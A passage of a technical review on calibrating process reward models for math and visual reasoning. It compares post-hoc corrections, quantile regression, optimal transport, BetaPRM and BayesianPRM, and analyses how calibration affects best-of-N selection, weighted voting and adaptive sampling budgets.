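Qiao and colleagues' own method, BayesianPRM, which weights the predictions of many reward heads, had the lowest average, at 0.123. The order of the three simple methods is less certain because results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of roughly 0.01 to 0.04, often as large as the differences between the methods.

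The table doesn't show whether temperature scaling helped the PRM, harmed it or had no effect. The PRM's average Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.260, while an uncorrected PRM elsewhere in the paper scored 0.209 on the same benchmarks (lower is better). But the researchers trained the uncorrected PRM on the full dataset and the corrected one on only 80% of it, and they don't report the second model's score before temperature scaling.

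The table shows that the temperatures fitted on the calibration set were wrong for the test questions on three of the four benchmarks. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of at most 0.25, and a very high temperature comes arbitrarily close to that. Temperature scaling scored worse than 0.25 on those three benchmarks, so a high enough temperature would have done better.

The calibration questions were probably much easier than the benchmark questions. Li and colleagues found that continuations succeed 85.7% of the time on average in the full dataset, although those continuations came from older models. InternVL3-8B answers 51.8% of questions correctly on average across the four benchmarks. If most of the confident scores in the calibration set were right, fitting would have lowered them little, if at all.

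The ECE supports this explanation. After correction, the average ECE was 0.290 for temperature scaling, 0.280 for isotonic regression and 0.297 for histogram binning. Isotonic regression and binning leave almost no ECE on the data used to fit them, and with a calibration set this large, their ECE should stay low on new questions of the same kind. Differences between prefixes with the same score raise the Brier score but can't by themselves produce an ECE of 0.28, so most of it must come from the change between calibration and test data.

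Overestimates make up about 94% of the squared error that remains after each of the three corrections, which is also what one would expect if the methods had learned their success rates from easier questions.

### What the two designs leave mixed together

Both studies show that a simple correction fitted on one set of questions can fail badly on another. The reason is much harder to determine from these studies because several things change at once.

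| | Park and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used to train the PRM | Mostly judgements of single steps | Share of successful rollouts |
| Calibration questions | MATH training questions | VisualPRM400K-v1.1 |
| Test questions | MATH500 and AIME | Four other benchmarks |
| Same generator for calibration and test | Yes | Yes |
| Same generator for PRM training labels | Usually not | No |
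| Information used by the best methods | Score, question and steps | Score, question, image and steps |

Neither study includes a PRM trained on pairwise comparisons, so neither directly tests the claim that PRMs calibrate badly because they were built for ranking. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the simple corrections failed on a PRM trained to predict success rates. This counts against the claim as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that the training objective is irrelevant. Measuring the objective's effect would require training two PRMs on the same prefixes, one with a ranking loss and one with cross-entropy, and applying the same corrections to both.

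The AIME results and those on all four image benchmarks reflect both the limits of the correction and a change in question difficulty. Post-hoc methods can do reasonably well when difficulty doesn't change. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores an answer by the fraction of its checked claims that pass, then tests corrections on a held-out half of the same data. Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.111 to 0.060 and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.111, while isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.088. That verifier isn't a PRM, so the comparison is only suggestive.

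*Calibrated Decision Rewards* offers a closer parallel, using harder mathematics. Its verifier judges complete answers, and the researchers fitted a Platt correction on 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems. On 1,758 problems that the generator mostly failed before training, the corrected score averaged 0.28, while accuracy was 0.17. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because choosing problems with low success rates makes almost any predictor look too optimistic.

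Park and colleagues could have separated the two causes by fitting the simple methods on AIME problems from earlier years. If temperature scaling still failed, its lack of an offset would be a likely reason. If isotonic regression achieved a low ECE but the Brier score stayed high, the remaining error would come from differences between prefixes that receive the same score.

On their project page, Park and colleagues attribute the overestimation to generator mismatch. This probably explains much of the error for the Llama models on MATH500. But it can't explain why the simple corrections failed on AIME, because each calibration set came from the same generator as the test prefixes. A correction fitted to that set already accounts for the generator's average weakness, at least on MATH questions.

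The results for BayesianPRM suggest that matching the generator can lower the Brier score considerably. BayesianPRM's average Brier score was 0.173 in Qiao and colleagues' main experiment, where the labels came from the older InternVL2.5 models, and 0.123 in their comparison with the calibration methods, where the 20% calibration split had labels from InternVL3-8B. The researchers describe no other relevant difference, but they didn't set up the two results as a controlled comparison.

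Changing the generator should matter less for a verifier that judges finished answers, because a finished answer is right or wrong regardless of which model wrote it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fitted its Platt correction on answers from other models, and the corrected score still had an ECE of only 0.074 on answers the generator wrote during training.

Temperature scaling fits one parameter and uses only the PRM's score. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning changes the PRM by adding small matrices to every fourth layer and a new output layer. It can use everything in the question and the steps. When the fine-tuned PRM is better calibrated than the temperature-scaled one, the reason could be the extra information, the larger number of parameters or the quantile loss.

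Ma and colleagues' results partly test whether the quantile loss explains the large gains. They also used quantile regression, but trained only a single linear layer on the PRM's frozen internal representation. On AIME, the linear layer's Brier scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.33 across the six generators, worse than always answering 0.5, while Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM never exceeded 0.08. Errors before calibration were also higher in Ma and colleagues' evaluation, so it is fairer to compare relative improvements. The linear layer reduced error by about 47% on average, and fine-tuning reduced it by about 83%. The quantile loss alone evidently doesn't produce the large gains. Fine-tuning the same parts of the PRM with ordinary cross-entropy would show whether the quantile loss contributes anything.

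## Calibration methods that use more than the score

Post-hoc corrections such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression use only the score of the process reward model (PRM). If they fail because the score lacks information, methods that also use the question and the steps should do better. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test of this, but they also differ in which generator produced their labels. That difference matters because an ordinary PRM is often badly calibrated even though it already takes the whole prefix as input.

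| Method | What the researchers train | Generator behind the labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | Small additions to a finished PRM | The one in use | Three quantiles of the success probability |
| Conditional optimal transport | Separate networks on top of a frozen PRM | The one in use | Any quantile |
| BetaPRM | A new PRM | The one behind the original training labels | A success probability and its reliability |
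| BayesianPRM | A new PRM with 20 output heads, and a network that weights them | Either | A success probability |

### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues start with labels from rollouts by the generator whose success the PRM should predict. They replace the PRM's "good" and "bad" outputs with three that predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is the value that the success probability falls below in 10% of similar cases.

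Each new output's weights start as the weights for "good" minus the weights for "bad", so at first all three outputs equal the original score. Training then adjusts these weights along with a few low-rank matrices added to the attention weights in every fourth layer. The original weights don't change, so the original score is still available for ranking.

For quantile level β, prediction r and rollout label p̃, the loss is

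$$L_\beta = \beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ r - \tilde p),$$

averaged over the three levels. Suppose the PRM predicts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for a prefix, and 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, so the label is 0.25:

| Quantile level | Prediction | Too high by | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 |

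The average is 0.092. The 90% output is the furthest from the label but adds little to the loss, because most labels should lie below it.

Raising a prediction slightly increases the quantile loss at a rate of 1 − β for each label below it and decreases the loss at a rate of β for each label above it. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel, which happens when a fraction β of the labels lies below the prediction. That prediction is the β-quantile. In the earlier example, five prefixes with a score of 0.9 had success rates of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A model that could not tell them apart would predict a low quantile of 0.25, a median of 0.75 and a high quantile of 1 for all five. The quantile loss trains the model to predict this spread, but the model needs the fine-tuned layers to tell the prefixes apart.

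The predicted spread also includes rollout noise. Even if a success probability were known to be exactly 0.5, the 10% and 90% quantiles of an eight-rollout label would be 0.25 and 0.75. Park and colleagues compute their calibration results from the median output, so those results don't show whether 10% of the labels fall below the 10% output.

Conformal prediction gives a proven guarantee for the lower quantile. It checks the predictions against held-out labels and lowers them until enough labels lie above them. The proof assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when the calibration questions come from MATH and the test questions from the much harder AIME.

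MATH500 is the cleanest test of whether the prefix adds information, because the calibration and test questions are similar. Fine-tuning had a lower Brier score there than the score-only corrections, as expected if the score lacks information. But its advantage over a perfect recalibration of the score can be very small. Such a recalibration would lower the Brier score by at least the square of the expected calibration error (ECE). For solutions from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the result would be at most 0.130, compared with 0.127 for fine-tuning.

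On AIME, fine-tuning removed most of the overestimation, though the effect varied by model. The share of squared error due to overestimates fell from 97% to 38% for R1-Llama-8B, but only from 97% to 91% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Conditional optimal transport

Ma and colleagues object that quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantile levels before training, and that its predicted quantiles can cross because they are separate outputs. For example, a PRM might predict 0.62 for the 80% quantile and 0.58 for the 90% quantile, but a true 90% quantile can't be lower than the 80% quantile.

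Their alternative uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If the cost is squared distance and the values lie on a line, the optimal plan keeps them in order. For example, moving 0.2 to 0 and 0.8 to 0.5 costs 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while swapping the destinations costs 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73.

Suppose the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is the distribution of success probabilities for one kind of prefix. A map that keeps the order sends 0.1 to the 10% quantile and 0.5 to the median, so the transport map is the quantile function. With a different starting distribution, getting a quantile from the map requires first converting the quantile level into the starting value at that level.

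The map is conditional because it depends on the PRM's hidden state, the thousands of numbers that the PRM computes for a prefix before producing its score. The method works in four steps:

1. A small network compresses the hidden state.
2. A second network combines the result with a starting value x and computes a function that is convex in x.
3. The slope of this function at x is the predicted success probability. The slope of a convex function never falls as x rises, so the quantiles cannot cross.
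4. A further convex network, trained in opposition to the second, pushes the predicted distribution toward the rollout labels.

The PRM itself stays frozen. Training stops when the predicted quantiles come closest to covering the right share of labels on held-out questions.

Sorting the predictions is an easy fix for crossing. If levels a < b have crossed predictions q<sub>a</sub> > q<sub>b</sub>, swapping them lowers the sum of their quantile losses by (b − a)(q<sub>a</sub> − q<sub>b</sub>), whatever the label is. Interpolating between trained levels gives predictions for the levels in between. So lower error would be a better reason to prefer optimal transport.

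Ma and colleagues compared it with their simplified quantile regression, a linear layer that predicts 11 quantiles. The table averages the Brier scores over the six generators that Park and colleagues had used:

| PRM | Questions | Uncorrected | Linear quantile layer | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | MATH | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| Qwen PRM | AIME | 0.576 | 0.297 | 0.205 |
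| ReasonEval | MATH | 0.235 | 0.177 | 0.171 |
| ReasonEval | AIME | 0.548 | 0.337 | 0.294 |
| Math-Shepherd | MATH | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.151 |
| Math-Shepherd | AIME | 0.217 | 0.324 | 0.331 |

Optimal transport lowered the Qwen PRM's Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH and 66% on AIME. The MATH result is weaker evidence because 80% of those questions were in the training data.

The baseline is also at a disadvantage because Ma and colleagues used its median as the point prediction but used the mean for optimal transport, and the mean minimizes the Brier score. If five indistinguishable prefixes have labels of 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, predicting the median gives a Brier score of 0.25 and predicting the mean gives 0.16. The quantile loss, which doesn't have this bias, also favours optimal transport, by 37% on MATH and 34% on AIME. But the methods are about equal for the two R1 generators on AIME.

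### Where optimal transport made calibration worse

Optimal transport raised the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216 on MATH and from 0.453 to 0.547 on AIME when ReasonEval scored solutions from Qwen-2.5-7B. When the Math-Shepherd PRM scored AIME solutions, optimal transport raised the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.466 for R1-Qwen-7B and from 0.175 to 0.428 for R1-Llama-8B.

Ma and colleagues suggest that optimal transport inherits the base PRM's ranking quality and cannot recover from unreliable signals. The AIME results for R1-Qwen-7B don't fit this explanation well. In the best-of-64 tests that Park and colleagues ran, Math-Shepherd picked the right answer to 30% of the problems, the Qwen PRM to 27% and ReasonEval to none. After optimal transport, ReasonEval had the lowest Brier score of the three (0.219) and Math-Shepherd the highest. This order is the opposite of what the explanation predicts,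 although best-of-64 tests measure how well a PRM ranks complete answers, which may differ from how well it ranks prefixes.

A change in question difficulty, which the paper also lists as a limitation, better explains the Math-Shepherd failures. Overestimates make up 97% of the remaining error for R1-Qwen-7B, as one would expect if the map had carried over success rates from MATH. ReasonEval's failure on MATH, where leaving the score unchanged would have worked better, needs another explanation because most of those questions were in the training data. The map probably fit poorly. The paper mentions that training can be unstable when the networks receive the full hidden state, and the settings were tuned separately for each model.

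### How much of the gain needs the prefix

The paper doesn't include a score-only correction such as isotonic regression, so its results don't directly show that the hidden state helps. But the published errors allow a rough comparison with a correction that subtracts the same constant from every score.

If a PRM's scores are too high by b on average, subtracting b lowers the Brier score by b². For the Qwen PRM on MATH, 96% to 98% of the squared error comes from overestimates, so b is close to the ECE. Subtracting b would lower the Brier score by about 33% on average, more than the 25% from the linear quantile layer and not far below the 44% from optimal transport.

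On AIME, a fair test has to use the constant from MATH. If the average overestimate is b on MATH and b′ on AIME, subtracting b lowers the AIME Brier score by b(2b′ − b). The third column estimates the result from the published ECEs:

| Generator | Uncorrected | MATH constant subtracted | Linear quantile layer | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
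| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

On average, the constant does about as well as the linear quantile layer, even though the layer uses the whole hidden state. Optimal transport beats the constant for five of the six generators. For the two R1 models, both trained methods do much better than the constant. These models succeed often on MATH and rarely on AIME, so a correction has to depend on how hard the question is, and the hidden state evidently contains some information about that.

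### Two evaluations of the same PRMs

The results of Ma and colleagues are hard to compare with those of Park and colleagues because the later paper reports a higher uncorrected Brier score for the Qwen PRM with every generator, on both sets of questions. The relative gap is largest for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where the later paper reports 0.449 and the earlier one reports 0.194.

The released dataset contains questions, prefixes and estimated success probabilities, but not PRM scores. Ma and colleagues therefore probably had to compute the scores again, and a small difference in how they formatted the input could have changed them, though this is only a guess. The papers also give different numbers of AIME problems for their best-of-N experiments, 60 in the first and 90 in the second. Each year has two exams of 15 questions, so 60 is the right total for 2024 and 2025.

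The corrected scores differ even more. On AIME, the Brier scores after optimal transport are 2.5 to 6 times as high as those Park and colleagues report after fine-tuning. Some of this gap may come from the different starting scores. The rest could be because changing the PRM's own layers works better than reading a frozen hidden state, but we can't tell from the simplified baseline in the later paper. Qiao and colleagues left optimal transport out of their comparison because they found no public implementation.

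### BetaPRM and success counts

The other two methods train a new PRM instead of correcting an existing one. BetaPRM, introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, predicts a success probability and how reliable that prediction is. It represents both with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The mean μ serves as the usual score, and the concentration κ is higher when the distribution is narrower.

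The concentration of a Beta distribution, which is the sum of its two parameters, works much like a number of rollouts. Li and colleagues use the standard rule that Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + N − k) after k successes in N rollouts. If the starting distribution is Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability as equally likely, then 6 successes in 8 rollouts give Beta(7, 3), with a concentration of 10 and a mean of 7/10.

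BetaPRM computes μ from the "Yes" and "No" outputs, as an ordinary PRM does, and κ from an additional linear layer. Training maximizes the probability of the observed number of successes. For a prediction of μ = 0.75 and 16 rollouts, the probabilities are:

| Successes out of 16 | Probability with κ = 8 | Probability with κ = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.6% | 20.5% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 0.015% |

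A high concentration κ lowers the loss when the count is close to the prediction and raises it a lot when the count is far away. The model should therefore learn a high κ for prefixes it can predict well and a low κ for the others.

The loss also includes a penalty proportional to κ·|μ − K/N|, where K is the number of successes. The penalty is never negative, so it can only push κ down, although the paper describes it as encouraging high concentration when prediction and count agree. Rollout noise keeps K/N from matching μ exactly even when μ is right, so κ should come out lower than the counts alone would justify. The penalty still raised best-of-16 accuracy by an average of one percentage point.

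The paper argues that ordinary training treats the ratio K/N as if it were the exact success probability. But cross-entropy on that ratio already is a likelihood for the count:

$$-\tfrac{K}{N}\log s - \left(1-\tfrac{K}{N}\right)\log(1-s) = -\tfrac{1}{N}\log\left[s^{K}(1-s)^{N-K}\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the binomial probability of K successes, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on s. BetaPRM adds an estimate of the spread, but there is no strong reason to expect its mean to be better calibrated.

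Qiao and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM on the same data and found average Brier scores of 0.225 for BetaPRM and 0.209 for the standard PRM. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the generator, the scores were 0.264 and 0.249. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they don't prove that BetaPRM is worse, but they give no sign of an improvement.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* measures answer selection and does not report Brier scores or ECE. BetaPRM beat a standard PRM at selecting answers by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model. Part of this gain may come from BetaPRM's selection rule, which has two settings chosen from a grid of 15 combinations, while the standard PRM averages its step scores.

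BetaPRM also does not correct for a change of generator. Its concentration describes how well the model can predict the success of the generators used to produce its training labels. A weaker generator could fail when continuing from a prefix with a high score and a high concentration.

### BayesianPRM and disagreement between heads

Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to handle both the PRM's own error and the mismatch between generators. They attach 20 output heads to one language model and train every head with cross-entropy on 80% of the data. They add a different fixed random network to each head to keep the heads from becoming identical.

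A separate network then learns from the other 20% how to weight the heads for each prefix. For each labelled prefix, the researchers calculate the probability each head gives to the observed number of successes. The ideal weight is proportional to this probability raised to the power 20, so if one head's probability is 10% lower than another's, its weight is only 12% of the other's. New prefixes have no counts, so the network predicts the weights from the hidden state and the 20 predictions.

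The last step lowers the result. It multiplies the weight of each head by e<sup>−r/0.05</sup>, where r is that head's prediction, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table shows the effect for three heads with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 before this step:

| Predictions of the heads | Weighted average before | Weighted average after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.745 | 0.72 |
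| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The reduction depends on how much the heads disagree. If all of them predict 0.9, the score stays at 0.9 even when the generator in use almost never succeeds. The heads learn from the same labels, so they can easily agree on a value that is right for the original generator and wrong for a weaker one. Lowering the scores may help on average, but it uses no information about which generator will continue.

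In the main experiment, BayesianPRM lowered the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173 without any labels from the generator in use. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the generator, the score fell from 0.249 to 0.221. These gains come entirely from fewer or smaller overestimates, since the part of the score due to underestimates rose from 0.015 to 0.026 in the main experiment and from 0.027 to 0.056 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction works in only one direction and is most useful when overestimation dominates.

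Developers also have to set the strength of the reduction by hand. The researchers compared four strengths by best-of-16 accuracy on the same four benchmarks used for the final evaluation, and the best strength differed between MMStar and MathVision. Removing either the learned weights or the final reduction worsened all four calibration error measures on MathVision. The researchers compared BayesianPRM with a plain average of the 20 heads only on answer selection, where BayesianPRM scored 56.5% and the plain average 55.4%. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in calibration a plain average would have achieved.

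BayesianPRM also beat quantile regression when both had labels from the generator in use. Both methods read the prefix and both beat the three score-only corrections, which supports the view that the score lacks information. But BayesianPRM's result without such labels (0.173) is almost as good as quantile regression's with them (0.167). A better PRM can apparently make up for some of the missing information about the generator.

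### What these methods cost

Generating rollouts takes more compute than any other part of quantile regression or optimal transport, and the rollouts have to come from the generator in use. Ma and colleagues had to train 18 separate maps, one for each pairing of six generators with three PRMs.

A developer who replaces the generator or trains it further needs new rollouts and a new fit. Changing how the generator samples its answers can also make these necessary. Park and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.7 throughout, and a different temperature could change the same model's success probabilities.

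BetaPRM and the main version of BayesianPRM avoid this extra work by reusing existing labels, but those labels must include the number of successes for each prefix. According to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, VisualPRM400K-v1.1 is the only known public PRM dataset that includes these counts. Training BetaPRM took about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training BayesianPRM took less than 20 hours on four newer H100s, and the method increased the number of parameters by only 0.5%.

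All four methods also depend on what the underlying model can detect. Optimal transport is the most limited by this because it can't change the hidden state it reads. On AIME, the uncorrected Math-Shepherd PRM had an average Brier score of 0.217, almost as low as the 0.205 that the Qwen PRM reached after optimal transport. A developer who lacks the budget for rollouts may therefore gain as much from trying another PRM as from correcting the current one.

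## What happens when reward scores are used as probabilities

A badly calibrated score can still be useful, because many programs never treat it as a probability. The table lists common uses, starting with those that need the least calibration.

| Use | What the score has to get right |
|---|---|
| Return the highest-scoring answer | The order of answers to one question |
| Multiply step scores or weight votes | Order and relative size |
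| Answer only above a cost-based threshold | The chance that the returned answer is right |
| Choose how many answers to sample | The generator's success probability before the first step, and its uncertainty |
| Send a question to a stronger model | The success probabilities of both generators |

### Returning the highest-scoring answer

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express as a formula. Rank every answer the generator might give to a question by its score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the share of right answers at rank u. The highest of N random ranks has the density N u<sup>N−1</sup>, so the accuracy of best-of-N is

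$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

The formula uses ranks rather than scores, so temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope, which preserve the ranking, don't change the accuracy. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can map different scores to the same value, so best-of-N may have to break ties.

For the same reason, these corrections can't repair a bad ranking. Suppose answers in the lower half of the ranking are right 40% of the time, those between the median and the 99th percentile are right 80% of the time, and those in the top 1% are right only 30% of the time. A single random answer is then right 60% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 8 answers raises this to 76%, but picking from 64 lowers it to 56%, because the highest score then falls in the top 1% almost half the time.

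Gui and colleagues produced a failure of this kind by withholding the question from a reward model called Tulu while it scored 256 answers to each MATH500 problem. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. When the reward models were given the question, none showed a statistically supported decline. On public sets of answers from several fields, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

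### Combining step scores

Order is no longer enough when a program multiplies a PRM's step scores to rank whole solutions, because temperature scaling can change the winner:

| Step scores | Product | Step scores at T = 2 | Product at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.60 | 0.50 |

Averaging the step scores, as Qiao and colleagues do, has the same problem. Scaling changes the two averages from 0.900 and 0.893 to 0.75 and 0.81, which reverses their order.

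A high temperature also favours short solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, and five steps scored 0.85 each have a product of 0.44. At T = 2 the products are 0.13 and 0.17, so the shorter solution ranks higher. As T grows, every step score approaches 0.5, so the product comes to depend only on the number of steps.

Multiplying step scores makes sense if each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product is then the chance that the whole solution is correct. But if each score is the chance that the solution will end correctly, it already accounts for anything that might go wrong later, so the last score is the right estimate. If the score stays at 0.8 for three steps, for example, the solution has an 80% chance of ending correctly, but the product is 0.51.

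Experiments roughly agree with this reasoning. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* trained its PRM on soft rollout labels and found that the last score selected answers better than the minimum or product of the step scores. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels, which may not reflect mistakes in earlier steps, and much better for PRMs trained on automatic labels such as Math-Shepherd's.

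Some PRMs give scores that can be any real number, so the scores are not probabilities. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore takes the minimum step score for three such PRMs and multiplies step scores only for PRMs trained as classifiers. Multiplying unbounded scores can give absurd results because two negative scores have a positive product.

### Weighted voting

A program can add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and return the answer with the highest total. *SCAN* (2025) found that this weighted voting did better than picking the single highest-scoring solution when each solution's score was its lowest step score.

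Temperature scaling can change the winner of a weighted vote, because the vote adds up the scores. Suppose one answer has a single vote with a score of 0.9 and another has two votes with scores of 0.4 each. The first answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8, but at T = 2 it loses by 0.75 to 0.90. At very high temperatures every vote counts about 0.5, which amounts to ordinary majority voting.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, work out what the weights should be. They assume that the generator gives the right answer with probability q and otherwise picks one of m − 1 wrong answers, each equally likely. They also assume that responses and their scores are independent once the right answer is known. Let f₁(s) be how often right responses get the score s, and f₀(s) how often wrong ones do. If a candidate answer is right, then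 every response that gives it is right, and each of these responses adds the same kind of evidence:

$$w = \log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q} .$$

The first term comes from the PRM and the second from the generator. The candidate with the largest sum of weights is the most probable answer.

The formula becomes simpler if the score is already a calibrated probability p that the response is right. By Bayes' rule, f₁/f₀ equals the odds p/(1 − p) divided by the overall odds of a right response. If those overall odds are q/(1 − q), they cancel with the generator's term, leaving

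$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(m-1) .$$

With two candidate answers, a response with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.2, one with p = 0.5 gets zero, and one with p = 0.2 gets −1.4. With five candidates, the weight is zero at p = 0.2, the accuracy of random guessing. The correct weight to add up is therefore the log-odds of p rather than p itself, even when p is perfectly calibrated.

In ordinary weighted voting, even a low score adds to an answer's total, so enough bad responses can outvote a good one. Five responses with the same answer and a score of 0.2 each beat one response with a score of 0.9, by 1.0 to 0.9. With two candidate answers and log-odds as weights, the totals are −6.9 and 2.2, so the single response wins.

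Kuang and colleagues' most successful practical version uses the weight logit(s) − logit(b). They try many values of b on labelled questions and keep the one with the best voting accuracy. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer wins, because dividing all the logits by T, including b's, divides every answer's total by T. The threshold b shifts the logits, like the offset in Platt scaling, but the researchers fit it for accuracy, so it produces good voting weights rather than probabilities.

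The experiments covered 35 pairs of generators and PRMs. The table shows accuracy for five of the seven PRMs, averaged over five generators, on MATH questions with 32 responses each. The upper bound uses the correct answers to the test questions to estimate the weights, which a real system could not do.

| PRM | Best-of-32 | Majority vote | Votes weighted by score | Votes weighted by logit | Upper bound |
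|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen model trained on human step labels | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama PRM, Mistral data | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama PRM, DeepSeek data | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

Logit weights had the highest accuracy of the four practical methods in every row, by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Majority voting doesn't use the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. It differs for Skywork, probably because those results come from partly different responses, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

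Across all pairs, logit weights needed 37.1% of the samples on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500 to match the accuracy of ordinary weighted voting. This reduction in samples looks larger than the gains in accuracy because extra samples add little accuracy by that point. With 112 responses per MATH500 question, logit weights changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 2.4 points for the same five PRMs.

Kuang and colleagues also estimated f₁ and f₀ directly. This follows the theory more closely but usually did worse than logit weights. With the Qwen PRM, direct estimation reached 60.2% accuracy, below ordinary weighted voting. This seems to happen because the same score means different things on different questions. When they replaced the PRM with simulated scores that followed the same two distributions on every question, direct estimation did best, with 57.1% accuracy against 55.8% for logit weights and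 54.9% for ordinary weighted voting.

The method transferred fairly well between subjects. With a different PRM and questions from 11 subjects, including law and physics, logit weights fitted on one subject averaged 58.2% on the others, compared with 57.6% for ordinary weighted voting.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

Instance-adaptive scaling (IAS), which Park and colleagues proposed, needs an actual probability. The idea is to sample few answers to easy questions and many to hard ones. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all N answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For at least one right answer with probability C,

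$$1-(1-p)^N \ge C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

The inequality changes direction in the last step because log(1 − p) is negative. The program rounds N up and stops at a fixed maximum, which was 64 in the main experiments. With C = 0.99, the rule gives:

| Success probability | Answers to sample |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.2255 (Llama-3.2-1B's average on MATH500) | 19 |
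| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.0042 (the same model's average on AIME) | 1,095 |

If the PRM gives a score of 0.9 to a question with a true success probability of 0.2255, the program samples two answers to reach its 99% target, but the chance that at least one is right is only 40%. Temperature scaling cannot lower a score from above 0.5 to below 0.5, so even after scaling, the program would sample at most seven answers to this question. With seven answers, the chance that at least one is right is 83%.

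A calibrated average isn't enough for this rule either. Suppose a score of 0.5 covers two equally common kinds of question, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is calibrated, but with seven samples per question, the chance of at least one right answer is 76% on average. Nearly all the failures are on the hard questions, and extra samples on the easy ones don't reduce those failures.

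Park and colleagues address this with the 10% quantile from their fine-tuned PRM, which would be 0.1 in this example and lead to 44 samples. Ma and colleagues keep the whole predicted distribution and choose the smallest N for which the average chance of a right answer reaches C, which would be 38 here.

Park and colleagues also prove that if the predicted lower bound holds for 90% of questions, the chance of success is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The proof assumes that the test questions are like the calibration questions, that N has no maximum, and that the PRM always recognises a right answer when there is one.

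### Tests of the sampling rule

For best-of-N, Park and colleagues set the budget from the question alone, before any solution steps had been generated. The uncorrected Qwen PRM led to an average of about 1.04 samples on MATH500, so it must have given almost every question a score of at least 0.99. Such high scores are less strange if they describe the correctness of steps, since a solution without any steps contains no mistakes. But they made the rule useless, because every generator's accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of what it achieved with a single sample.

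The next table shows the results when the fine-tuned PRM set the budget. The original PRM still chose the answer, so the ranking was the same in all conditions. The percentages in brackets show what share of the 64 samples the program used.

| Generator | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 64 samples | MATH500, calibrated rule | AIME, 64 samples | AIME, calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% (64%) | 0.0% | 1.7% (100%) |
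| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% (36%) | 5.0% | 3.3% (97%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% (25%) | 15.0% | 15.2% (94%) |
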